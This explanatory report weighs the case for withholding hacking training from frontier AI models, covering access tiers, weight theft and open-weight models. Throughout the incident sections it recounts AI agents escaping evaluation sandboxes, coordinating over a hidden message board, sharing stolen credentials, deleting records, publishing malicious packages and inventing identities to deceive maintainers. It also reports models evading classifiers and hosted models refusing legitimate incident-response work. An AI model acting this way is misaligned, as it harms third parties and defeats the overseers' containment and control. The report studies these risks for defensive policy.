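Anthropic tested the access tiers by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage attack challenges five times each. Without approval, safeguards blocked the first prompt in all 50 trials. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46 trials, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this rate is effectively the same as the model's score without safeguards.

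The Red Team result shows that approved testers lose almost nothing. The four completed attacks under Defense Access are more worrying, because that tier is not meant for attacks and Anthropic aims to approve applicants within two days. Unapproved users completed no attacks, which is encouraging, but the classifiers recognised these challenges at once, and an attacker trying to avoid detection may be harder to recognise.

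By December, access had widened a great deal. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can now apply for Defense Access to Mythos 5.2, a newer and stronger model. Red Team reviews now take longer than the two-week target because of demand. Security firms can apply separately to use Claude for clients, but Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the model directly.

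### OpenAI's cyber models and tiers

OpenAI started with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In spring 2026, it offered GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for more specialised work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive about security requests. The difference between GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.5 was therefore partly in the weights, unlike the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

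In August, OpenAI introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, along with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only businesses can currently apply for Red.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the limits that researchers set. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI claims the model beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Approved users therefore get a more skilled model as well as fewer refusals.

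This combines gating with a form of withholding, since OpenAI gave the specialised model security training that the general model apparently lacks. But it withholds only additional skill from the general model, GPT-6 Astra, which had already reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber risk and so needs strong safeguards of its own.

The tier also determines which models a defender can use with fewer refusals. These are the rules at the end of November, according to OpenAI:

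| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

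The exception for GPT-6 Astra applies to Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. Even then, an administrator has to enable Daybreak, which is off by default.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about giving defenders its newest models. OpenAI's Blue users get no extra freedom with GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic blocks most attack work in that tier, so a defender who needs to write an exploit has to qualify for a higher tier at either company.

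### What gating can't cover

A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without classifiers or identity checks. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, stealing the public product would be as damaging as stealing the restricted one. Anthropic must also run Fable 5 on enough machines to serve the public, which probably gives a thief more places to attack. OpenAI can keep GPT-6 Cyber on fewer machines because it is a separate model, though the weights of GPT-6 Astra would still be valuable to a thief.

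Open-weight models have no access restrictions. As they improve, restricting a closed model achieves less, because attackers have a better alternative. mtslive argues that a later public release does less harm if defenders first use early access to fix the most important software, and suggests opening Mythos to Glasswing partners, then to all security teams and eventually to everyone, with light safeguards. Anthropic's changes up to December look like the first half of that plan, but the benefit depends on users installing the fixes before attackers get a comparable model.

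Gating also does little to control a model's behaviour inside the laboratory. Anthropic has "helpful-only" versions of its models with no safeguards. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed over the summer happened during the companies' own evaluations, so better identity checks for customers would not have prevented them.

Ordinary internal use carries some of the same risk. Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. Preventing this takes secure sandboxes, close monitoring and training that teaches the model to respect limits. OpenAI tried such training with GPT-6 Cyber, using a simulation of the summer's break-in.

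## What protection does withholding the training give?

When a jailbreak, a theft or a developer's own test leaves a model running without its safeguards, the damage it can do depends on how well it can hack. Supporters of a limit therefore want developers to train less hacking skill into models. They also hope that delaying this skill will give defenders time to patch vulnerabilities.

Withholding the training probably makes the hardest attacks less likely to succeed, but it does little against ordinary break-ins. At the 2026 pace of AI progress, the benefit lasts for months at most.

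### Less for a misuser to unlock

A jailbreak can give access only to skills the model already has. Someone who jailbroke Opus 4.8 would have had a model that completed a Firefox exploit in fewer than one in ten trials, while Mythos 5 succeeded in nearly nine in ten.

Access controls can also fail without a jailbreak. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems, days after its limited release. If the claim is true, they got in despite the vetting of official partners, and a weaker model would have given them less to use.

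This benefit shrinks as models become more capable in general. Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training and still finished more than half of the Firefox trials. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also judged it about as good as the Mythos models at attacking small, weakly secured company networks. Criminals who get in with a stolen password have little use for a browser exploit, so if they could get past the safeguards, a model like Opus 5 would be almost as useful to them as Mythos 5. Withholding the training hinders attackers more when they need new exploits for well-defended targets, but many of those attackers work for governments and can hire human experts instead.

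### What a thief would get

Stolen weights are more useful to an attacker if the model is much better at hacking than any the attacker can download for free. Withholding hacking training narrows that gap. It also makes more work for the thief, because someone who stole Opus 5 and wanted Mythos 5's skill with exploits would have to do the missing training themselves.

Doing the withheld training independently would take security tasks, reliable graders, and enough computing power for reinforcement learning (RL) on a very large model. Xiaomi's $2.6 million RL run gives a rough idea of the cost. A government could easily pay that, so withholding the training would only delay it. Withholding might deter a criminal group, which might find it cheaper to buy exploits from someone else.

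The April report was about people using Mythos Preview, which is much less serious than copying its weights. Those users would lose access as soon as Anthropic closed the account, whereas someone who stole the weights could keep them indefinitely.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

A less skilled model should also do less harm if it attacks something on its own initiative. Several models did this in 2026.

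In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal model on ExploitGym when the models broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's solutions. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems.

*Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by thezvi, quotes at length from Hugging Face's technical report, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July. Most achieved nothing. The agent spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and the only customer content it accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. OpenAI added that the agent had broken into three accounts at other services.

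This attack is probably the best case for withholding the training, because it depended partly on finding and exploiting new flaws. But Hugging Face described its own weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human could have found. The agent's main advantage was the number of things it could try.

The agents also worked together. Understanding AI reports that they had been using a server as a message board since May, and that one agent told the others when it found a way onto the internet. After OpenAI repaired the server in July, they took it over again within days and used the board to share credentials and techniques.

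Cooperation makes a reduction in skill less effective, since only one agent has to succeed. If n agents each find a way out with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

$$P(\text{escape}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 300 agents each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. Halving each agent's chance lowers this only to 78%. These invented numbers illustrate why a moderate loss of skill may not be enough to contain a large group of agents.

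### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic later published a longer analysis of how the models behaved:

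| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
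| Internal research model | Broke into third-party accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security vendor's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |

Anthropic first said that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

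Opus 4.7 weakens the argument that less skill means less harm, because Anthropic had experimented with reducing its cyber skill and it still attacked the same real company in four separate runs. Mythos 5 had far more skill, but its attack relied heavily on persistence. It kept looking for a way to register an account until it found one. Training a model on fewer browser exploits would not have prevented either incident.

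AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar problem at the British institute, where agents in a late-July test took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. That attempt depended largely on deceiving a person, which a model can learn to do without any training on hacking.

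### Skill and willingness

The incidents combine two things that are worth measuring separately:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Withholding is meant to lower the second factor. Training a model to respect limits lowers the first.

AISI's incident suggests that models with similar skill can differ greatly in their willingness to take unsanctioned action. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Epoch AI notes that both models can consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate network. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, but the difference is large.

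The instructions probably mattered too. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Some prompts also led the agents to conclude wrongly that the task had no permitted solution.

Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation and tested newer models on it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the best of the three at writing exploits, so a model can become more skilled while becoming less likely to take such actions.

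The Firefox scores can serve as a crude measure of success. Mythos 5's combined figure is then 0.80 × 0.884, or about 71%. It would fall to 42% if Mythos 5 had Opus 5's exploit skill, and to 27% if it had Opus 5's willingness. These figures aren't forecasts, because the real incidents did not involve Firefox, but they suggest that reducing willingness can help at least as much as withholding exploit skill.

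The 30% figure is uncertain. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, and in this test they were right. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

Training on attacks could conceivably make a model more willing to attack as well as more skilled at it, for example by teaching it that every target is an exercise. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, which appeared in some RL transcripts but did not become more common during training. Adding more alignment tasks to RL reduced it, which is a more direct remedy than leaving out security tasks.

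Isolating the test systems would have been an even more direct protection. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if those systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. Withholding the training matters most when such measures fail, as they did at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI within a few months in 2026.

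### What GPT-6 Astra did in simulation

OpenAI tried to make its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, more obedient. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

In simulations of the summer's incidents, however, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks reach a victim through software that the victim relies on. In the simulations, a model could try to solve a hard security task by attacking an unrelated open-source project, though no real project was at risk.

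The newsletter Transformer reports that Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities to deceive developers. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He thinks a fall in the behaviour from a high rate to almost zero on specific tests suggests that OpenAI was "papering over specific problems" without changing what causes the behaviour.

AISI's result fits his explanation, but it doesn't prove that Astra is more willing to attack than its predecessor. A more skilled model may get further with an attack that both models would start, so a higher rate can reflect skill as well as willingness. Astra is clearly more skilled. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that it exploited several unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, though it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. Separating the two explanations would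 require knowing how many attacks each model started.

The result does support one part of the case for withholding. If safety training removes a behaviour in one test but not in another, a developer has a reason to limit what the model can do when that training fails.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

One developer's restraint protects the public only until attackers can get the same skill elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

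The lower figure comes from 70 short security tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A full attempt at a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of the open-weight models.

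A lag of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April would end between early August and early November. AISI and Epoch AI both warn against this kind of forecast, because the lag is based on earlier models and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. The next set of results suggests their caution was justified.

### Better tools for the same weights

A model can become a better hacker without any further training. In November 2026, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, presented an agent framework, which is software that coordinates several copies of a model and gives them expert guidance. They ran it with GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, and compared the results with published ExploitGym scores:

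| Model and software | Tasks attempted | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 with Claude Code | 869 | 39 |
| GLM-5.2 with the new framework | 225 | 79 |
| GLM-5.3 with Claude Code | 869 | 130 |
| GLM-5.3 with the new framework | 485 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI | 869 | 129 |
| Mythos 5 with Claude Code | 869 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex CLI | 869 | 293 |

Security experts on the team chose the smaller sets of tasks, so comparing success rates would be wrong. The number of solved tasks is a fairer comparison because it counts every skipped task as a failure. But the framework had eight hours per task, while the published runs had six.

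The team's test on web applications is better controlled, because it compared the framework with an ordinary coding agent using the same model, tasks and time limit. When GLM-5.2 wasn't told where the flaw was, it solved 26 of the 40 tasks with the ordinary agent and 39 with the framework.

Part of the improvement came from human experts' guidance. GLM-5.3 solved 30 of 40 ExploitGym tasks with the full framework and 24 without that guidance. An attacker can therefore supply some of the knowledge that a developer left out of training. Someone has to write the guidance first, but others can then reuse it.

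Even without the framework, GLM-5.3 had matched GPT-5.5 on this test, so an open-weight model had reached the level of one of April's two leading closed models by November at the latest. With the framework, it still solved 90 fewer tasks than Mythos 5, which came out in June. On this evidence, open-weight models were catching up roughly as fast as AISI's estimate implies, but had not yet reached the Mythos models' exploit skill.

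### Retraining for a narrow job

Some attackers don't need a frontier model. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested Alibaba's Qwen models on a single graphics card without adding any security training. The models received a description of a known flaw and had to produce an input that triggered it. Every version, including one with only 4 billion parameters, solved most of the six easier tasks. The four harder tasks required a model with 27 billion parameters.

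In almost every run examined, the model identified the right function and the right mistake, even when it failed to produce a working input. Models that anyone can download can already do this basic analysis, so no developer can now withhold it from attackers. But the tests required only crashes, not exploits, and covered just ten known flaws.

Retraining can add more. The small privilege-escalation model described earlier cost about $121 to train. García-Carrasco and colleagues also cite another team's 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on one graphics card and did about as well as much larger commercial models at penetration testing in simulated networks.

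These examples weaken the case for withholding narrow skills from open-weight models. They matter less for closed models, because an ordinary customer who jailbreaks Opus 5 can't retrain its weights. No one has shown that $121 is enough to give a model the ability to exploit a modern browser, which is the skill Opus 5 most clearly lacked.

### Whether the skill moves elsewhere

A competitor's closed model can also supply the withheld skill. While Anthropic was leaving cyber training out of Opus 5, OpenAI was developing Astra, which it rated Critical for cyber risk in September. A customer who found Opus too weak could apply to OpenAI for access, and an attacker could try to jailbreak OpenAI's model instead.

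An attacker who switched to another developer's model would still face obstacles, because OpenAI has its own classifiers and monitoring, and open-weight models are weaker at exploitation. One firm's restraint therefore hinders attackers unless an equally skilled model is just as easy to misuse. It also reduces the number of highly skilled models that could leak, be stolen or break out of a test, which matters even if customers can get the skill from a competitor.

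### An estimate of the time bought

At its announcement, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models on general sale. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 22 of 32 steps on AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Opus 5 went on sale on 24 July, 108 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and AISI found that the two performed similarly across AISI's ranges.

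The time that withholding buys is the delay it causes before attackers can use a model at a given level. In symbols,

$$T = \min(t_{\text{withheld}},\, t_{\text{others}}) - \min(t_{\text{trained}},\, t_{\text{others}})$$

Here t_withheld is the date when the developer's public model reaches that level without the training, t_trained is the date when it would have done so with the training, and t_others is the date when another source offers the same skill. The first date is known. The other two require assumptions, and the answer changes a good deal with them:

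| Assumption | Period | Time bought |
|---|---|---:|
| A trained Opus would have matched Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement | 7 April to 24 July | 108 days |
| Opus 4.8 would have been the first Opus to match it, if Anthropic had trained it on cyber tasks | 28 May to 24 July | 57 days |
| A trained Opus would have matched it in April, but GPT-5.5 was an equally good substitute for attackers | April | A few weeks at most |

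The 108-day figure is probably too high for these ranges. It assumes that cyber training would have immediately made an Opus model as capable as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic says Mythos Preview had no such training either. If so, much of the delay came from restricting access to a stronger general model rather than withholding training.

The last row covers the objection about rivals. AISI found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on its expert-level CTF tasks, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public that spring with ordinary safeguards. If those safeguards were no harder to break than Anthropic's, withholding the skill from Opus added very little protection.

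The estimate also applies only to the kind of attack the ranges test. The ability to exploit a browser took longer to spread. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of the Firefox trials, and Opus 5 did not match that rate. Opus 5.5 probably did when it came out on 22 September, 168 days after the April announcement, since Anthropic reports that it at least equals Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its card. The 168-day figure holds only if Anthropic still left out the training and no rival supplied the skill first. GPT-5.6 Sol may well have supplied it by July, since it solved more ExploitGym tasks than Mythos 5.

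A few months can be enough time to fix a browser that updates itself, but it is much too short for a factory that stops its machines only once a year. Epoch AI thinks the restricted models had mainly helped security by July, pointing to a large rise in the number of serious vulnerabilities that companies disclosed and patched. But having more time doesn't guarantee that defenders will use it. thezvi asks why Hugging Face had not already fixed weaknesses that it called familiar.

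Defenders also need to be able to find the flaws during that time. From April, more than three months before the public got Opus 5, Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws. If Anthropic had withheld the skill from everyone, its partners would have had the same extra months but a weaker tool for finding flaws to patch.

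## What do defenders and safety testers lose?

Defenders use capable models to find software flaws before attackers do, so limiting training on hacking could leave more flaws in place. The limit could also make a model look safer in tests than it would be if someone stole and retrained it. How much defenders lose depends on which skills models still have without the training, and on whether anyone can fix flaws as fast as models find them.

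### What the Glasswing partners found

The best-known evidence of defensive value comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software in about a month. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

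Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Engadget's *Mozilla says it patched 271 Firefox vulnerabilities thanks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reports that Mozilla had not yet seen a kind of flaw that humans could find and the model couldn't.

The partners are not neutral, because Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage credits for the project and Mozilla helped Anthropic build the Firefox exploit test. Still, 271 fixes in Firefox, which anyone can download, are harder to exaggerate than an endorsement.

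Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported to them.

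### How much did Mythos add?

Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding vulnerabilities rose at the same time, and a company that scans far more code will find more bugs even with an old model. Nobody has published a comparison of Mythos Preview and an earlier model on the same code with the same budget.

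Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising flaws may be much easier than finding them. Brumley points out that in benchmarks, a hint naming the faulty function removes much of the search.

The hardest test was probably curl, a widely used data transfer tool whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and about twenty ordinary bugs, and raised four false alarms. In daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the hype around the model "primarily marketing", though he granted that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. His result is good evidence that Mythos Preview adds little when other models have already searched the code, but most software has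 never been searched that thoroughly.

A harsher verdict came in November from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) goes through Anthropic's public ledger of findings:

| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
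| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes. Garrity also traced 442 CVE entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had used only two of those flaws.

The count of 217 fixes probably understates what the project achieved. When the ledger opened in May, it listed 23,019 findings, the same number as Anthropic's open-source scan, so it seems to leave out what partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone would exceed the 217 in the ledger. Garrity's 442 CVE entries also suggest that the ledger omits some fixes, since developers usually publish an entry along with a fix. The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence against the project, because its aim was to fix flaws before anyone could exploit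 them.

Garrity's claim about the backlog is better supported. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, quotes Anthropic's admission in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate findings, and had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them. Stenberg received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity.

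### What a working exploit tells a defender

Skill at exploitation can shorten that backlog. Brumley says that models readily claim to have found a flaw when they haven't, and that naming a suspicious function doesn't prove that a flaw exists. An input that makes the program misbehave is much better evidence.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 suspicious places in a program, and 100 of them are real flaws. Checking each one takes an expert four hours, or 4,000 hours in all. Now suppose the model first tries to trigger every flaw, and produces a convincing result for 80 of the real ones and 9 of the false alarms:

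$$\text{share of reports that are real} = \frac{80}{80 + 9} \approx 90\%$$

The expert now needs 356 hours, though 20 real flaws go to the end of the queue because the model could not trigger them. These numbers are invented, but Epoch AI similarly attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms at Cloudflare and curl to its skill at writing exploits, which lets it test whether the flaws it suspects are real.

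A crash is enough to show that many memory errors are real, but a full exploit also shows how severe they are. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The exploit would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. A maintainer who sees that will probably act faster than one who reads that a check is missing. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both reported that the model combined several minor bugs into one serious attack. A defender who rated each bug separately might have put off fixing all of them.

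Ranking vulnerabilities matters because nobody can install every patch at once. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October, compared with around 100 a month in 2025, and credited AI bug hunting for the number. By mid-November, according to Hackaday, the year's CVE entries had reached roughly 95,000, but only about 200 of those flaws were on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Administrators would have a far easier job if they could identify those 200 in advance.

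An exploit alone can't show which flaws to fix first, since attackers also care about how many machines run the software and what those machines hold. The lack of an exploit is an even less reliable guide. If the success rates from the Firefox test carried over to 100 exploitable crashes, Mythos 5 would prove 88 of them exploitable and Opus 5 would prove 52. A team relying on Opus 5 might then treat the other 48 dangerous flaws as minor.

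### What defenders keep without the training

Models seem to stay fairly good at finding flaws when developers withhold cyber data and rewards. Opus 5 crashed almost as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Mythos 5, and a crash is also the easiest way to confirm a memory error. Anthropic wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

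Anthropic reports that businesses used Opus 4.7, through a product called Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic had experimented with reducing that model's cyber skill. Over a longer period, maintainers had patched 75 of the serious open-source flaws found in the Mythos Preview scan. The counts aren't a fair comparison of the models, because the businesses were repairing their own code and the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. But they suggest that a defender who controls the code can fix many flaws even with a weaker model.

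So defenders and testers mainly lose help with proving severity, combining minor bugs, and penetration testing, where the job is to break in. The loss to penetration testing could be large. Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and other frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

In the summer of 2026, though, few penetration testers lost anything because of how Anthropic trained Opus 5. The public version blocked penetration testing anyway, and approved testers could apply for a Mythos model. Defenders would lose much more if a developer withheld the training from its restricted models too, or if every developer did the same.

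### The refusals at Hugging Face

Defenders can also lose a model's help when it has the skill but safeguards block their requests. After the July break-in, Hugging Face needed to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first sent the log to frontier models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

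The team turned to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would have expected. OpenAI confirms part of this account, saying that Hugging Face was already using open-source models for its forensic work when OpenAI's staff got in touch.

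Hugging Face did not at first name the models that refused to help. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's longer account, published on 27 July, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Open Source For You (2026) adds OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Forlini names only Anthropic's models. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same way as launching one.

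This case is weak evidence against limiting training, because it shows what defenders lose when a model refuses. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it had the skill, but the classifiers kept the team from using it. GLM-5.2 was far worse at exploitation than Mythos 5 but could still decode the intruder's commands and put them in order.

The Opus model refused as well. It must have been older and weaker than Opus 5, which was not out yet, but Anthropic had still not loosened its safeguards enough for an incident responder. This weakens a possible argument that withholding helps in such a case because a model with less attack skill can safely have looser blocks.

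Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose a capable self-hosted model before an incident. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to the trusted access programme, and Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers incident response. Both schemes help most if a company applies early. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted less than five days.

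### Testing a model that never learned to hack

Developers test models partly to learn how much damage they could do in the wrong hands. For a customer who gets past the safeguards, the released model's own score is the right measure. A thief who copies the weights can train the model further, and the relevant number is then the best result that such training could reach. Write s(0) for the model's success rate as released and s(B) for the highest rate someone could achieve by retraining it with a budget of B. The released model's score falls short of the thief's by

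$$\Delta = s(B) - s(0)$$

Withholding security training lowers a model's score as released, s(0), but may barely change its score after a thief trains it further, s(B), because the thief can do the missing training. For example, a model might write working exploits in 60% of trials after security training, and 65% with more training. Without the security training it might score only 20%, but a thief could raise that to 60%. Withholding would then cut the published score by two-thirds while barely reducing the danger from theft.

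No developer has published these two numbers for a frontier model, and the results from smaller models differ. Training more than doubled PrivEsc-LLM's success rate on the kind of task it was trained for, while OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss added almost nothing. A developer can't assume the gap is either small or large.

The mistake would matter most in decisions about security. Anthropic sets its safeguards by a model's measured skill, which is sensible for customer-facing classifiers. But a company that used the same score to decide how heavily to guard the model's weights could protect them too lightly.

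Dan Lahav, who runs the testing company Irregular, makes a related argument in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). He says testers have to get a model as close as possible to the threat they want to measure. He was discussing whether tests should include controlled internet access, after his own company's faulty settings had accidentally let models online. But if the threat is someone who steals a model and can pay to retrain it, his reasoning implies that testers should retrain the model too.

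A developer can do this by training a copy of the model on the security tasks it withheld from the product, measuring the result, and then deleting the copy's weights. This takes computing power and requires the environments that the developer had declined to build or buy. Until it deletes the copy, the developer also has to protect a model with all the skill it wanted to avoid. But it would learn how much its policy achieves, which it can't learn from Anthropic's comparisons of finished models.

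### Training a copy to break the sandbox

A model skilled at hacking is also useful for testing the systems that contain other models. Forlini reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, which supplied software packages to the sandbox. If OpenAI had found and fixed that flaw first, the agents would have needed another way out.

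One proposal is to split a model into two copies, A and B, partway through training. The developer trains B to break out of its sandboxes and repairs each hole it finds until B can no longer escape. The developer then discards B and resumes A's ordinary training. None of the updates from B's break-ins reach A, so the product gets a more secure sandbox without being trained to escape.

It would be simpler for a developer to ask its current model to attack the sandbox, but a well-behaved model may ignore holes that a less scrupulous one would use. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's newer model is better at finding vulnerabilities and tries to escape less in controlled tests. Customers want that combination, but Copy B needs the determination to escape as much as the skill, and the developer can reward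 it for both.

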